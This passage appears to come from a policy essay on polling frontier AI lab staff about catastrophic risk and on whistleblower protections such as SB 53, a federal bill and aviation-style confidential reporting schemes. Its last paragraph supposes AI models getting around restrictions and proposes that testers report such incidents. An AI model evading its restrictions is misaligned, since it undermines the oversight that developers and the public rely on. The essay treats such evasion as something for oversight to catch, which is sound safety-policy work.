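Colleagues also share assumptions. They read the same test reports and may all have absorbed the same argument from a respected manager. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, averaging n answers is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

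n ÷ (1 + 0.2(n − 1))

For 500 employees, that comes to about five. A poll could measure employees' opinions accurately and still be a poor guide to the danger.

No published poll seems to have asked a random sample of frontier developers' staff for the odds of a catastrophe. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, has opened an anonymous survey to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and plans to publish a report. The survey asks about awareness of concerns, barriers to raising them and how companies handle them. Respondents need not name their employer, so AIWI screens out impostors with trivia that only insiders would know. AIWI promises to collect no metadata but also describes monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey, which shows how hard it is to verify people without tracking them.

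The staff letter of July 2026 that called for tools to pace AI development cannot substitute for a poll, because people who disagreed had nothing to sign, so it does not show what share of staff agreed. A copy of the signatures by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, lists 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories, and Fortune reports that the total later passed 1,300. Almost a quarter of the early signatories withheld their names, even though many colleagues had signed openly.

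Surveys of the wider field show how much the wording matters. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on more than 3,700 answers to the question "What worries you most about AI?" Only about 3 per cent of researchers mentioned existential risk, in industry and universities alike. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked researchers directly for the probability of such an outcome in their 2023 survey, the median answer was 5 per cent or more. Both results can be right, since someone may give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about misuse. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 survey because of how it framed the questions. A committee could reduce this kind of refusal by having sceptics help write its poll.

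### Protecting the people who answer

Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Employees may also distrust internal reporting channels. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

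California's SB 53 protects some of these people. Staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The company may not use a contract to stop them or punish them for reporting. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law leaves out contractors, who often do safety testing, and that the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation. An employee can also sue for damages.

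SB 53's list of recipients for warnings about catastrophic risk does not include city councils or state legislatures. California's general whistleblower law covers testimony to any public body holding a hearing or inquiry, but only about suspected violations of the law. It could protect an employee who testifies that a large developer published a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, because SB 53 makes such statements illegal. An employee who testifies that the company's honest and lawful plans are dangerous has less protection.

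The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law. According to CITP Blog's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and twice their lost wages, and no employment contract could waive these rights. In June 2026, two senators proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections that also covered contractors. Both were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

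They identify three gaps in these bills. Companies could still ask staff to sign unenforceable secrecy agreements, which discourage people from speaking up if they don't know the agreements are unenforceable. The SEC already treats imposing such an agreement as a violation in itself, and one case ended in an $18 million penalty. The bills would also leave unpaid outside testers unprotected, and they do not clearly stop a company from taking back an employee's shares.

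*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks at whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, and suggests that programmes work better if they offer financial rewards, protection and anonymous reporting. Thirty cases can't show how much each of these adds, and the sample leaves out people who stayed silent. Rewards could also tempt someone to exaggerate a risk that nobody can check, so I would tie rewards to records and events rather than to alarming estimates.

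Under existing law, a committee can ask a company to release staff from confidentiality agreements, as Philip Morris released its two scientists in 1994. It can also subpoena people who already want to talk, because a private contract generally does not excuse a witness from answering a subpoena. A closed deposition keeps their evidence from the press, although their employer may still learn who testified.

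Aviation has gone further by limiting punishment for people who report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood when they could descend. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's. The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports the following year, and it removes names before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

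Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers but kept the reports confidential and shielded those who reported from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 in the previous year to 980 in the first year of the new system. Protection can't explain the whole increase, because controllers could now be punished for failing to report. But the legal duty might have produced far fewer frank accounts without protection from punishment.

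These schemes collect mistakes and near misses, which are easier to describe than a belief about the odds of disaster. An AI version could ask testers to report every time a model got around a restriction, and give a developer some relief from fines if it passed the report on promptly. The relief would have to exclude deliberate concealment, or a company could escape punishment for hiding a danger by reporting it just before investigators found it.
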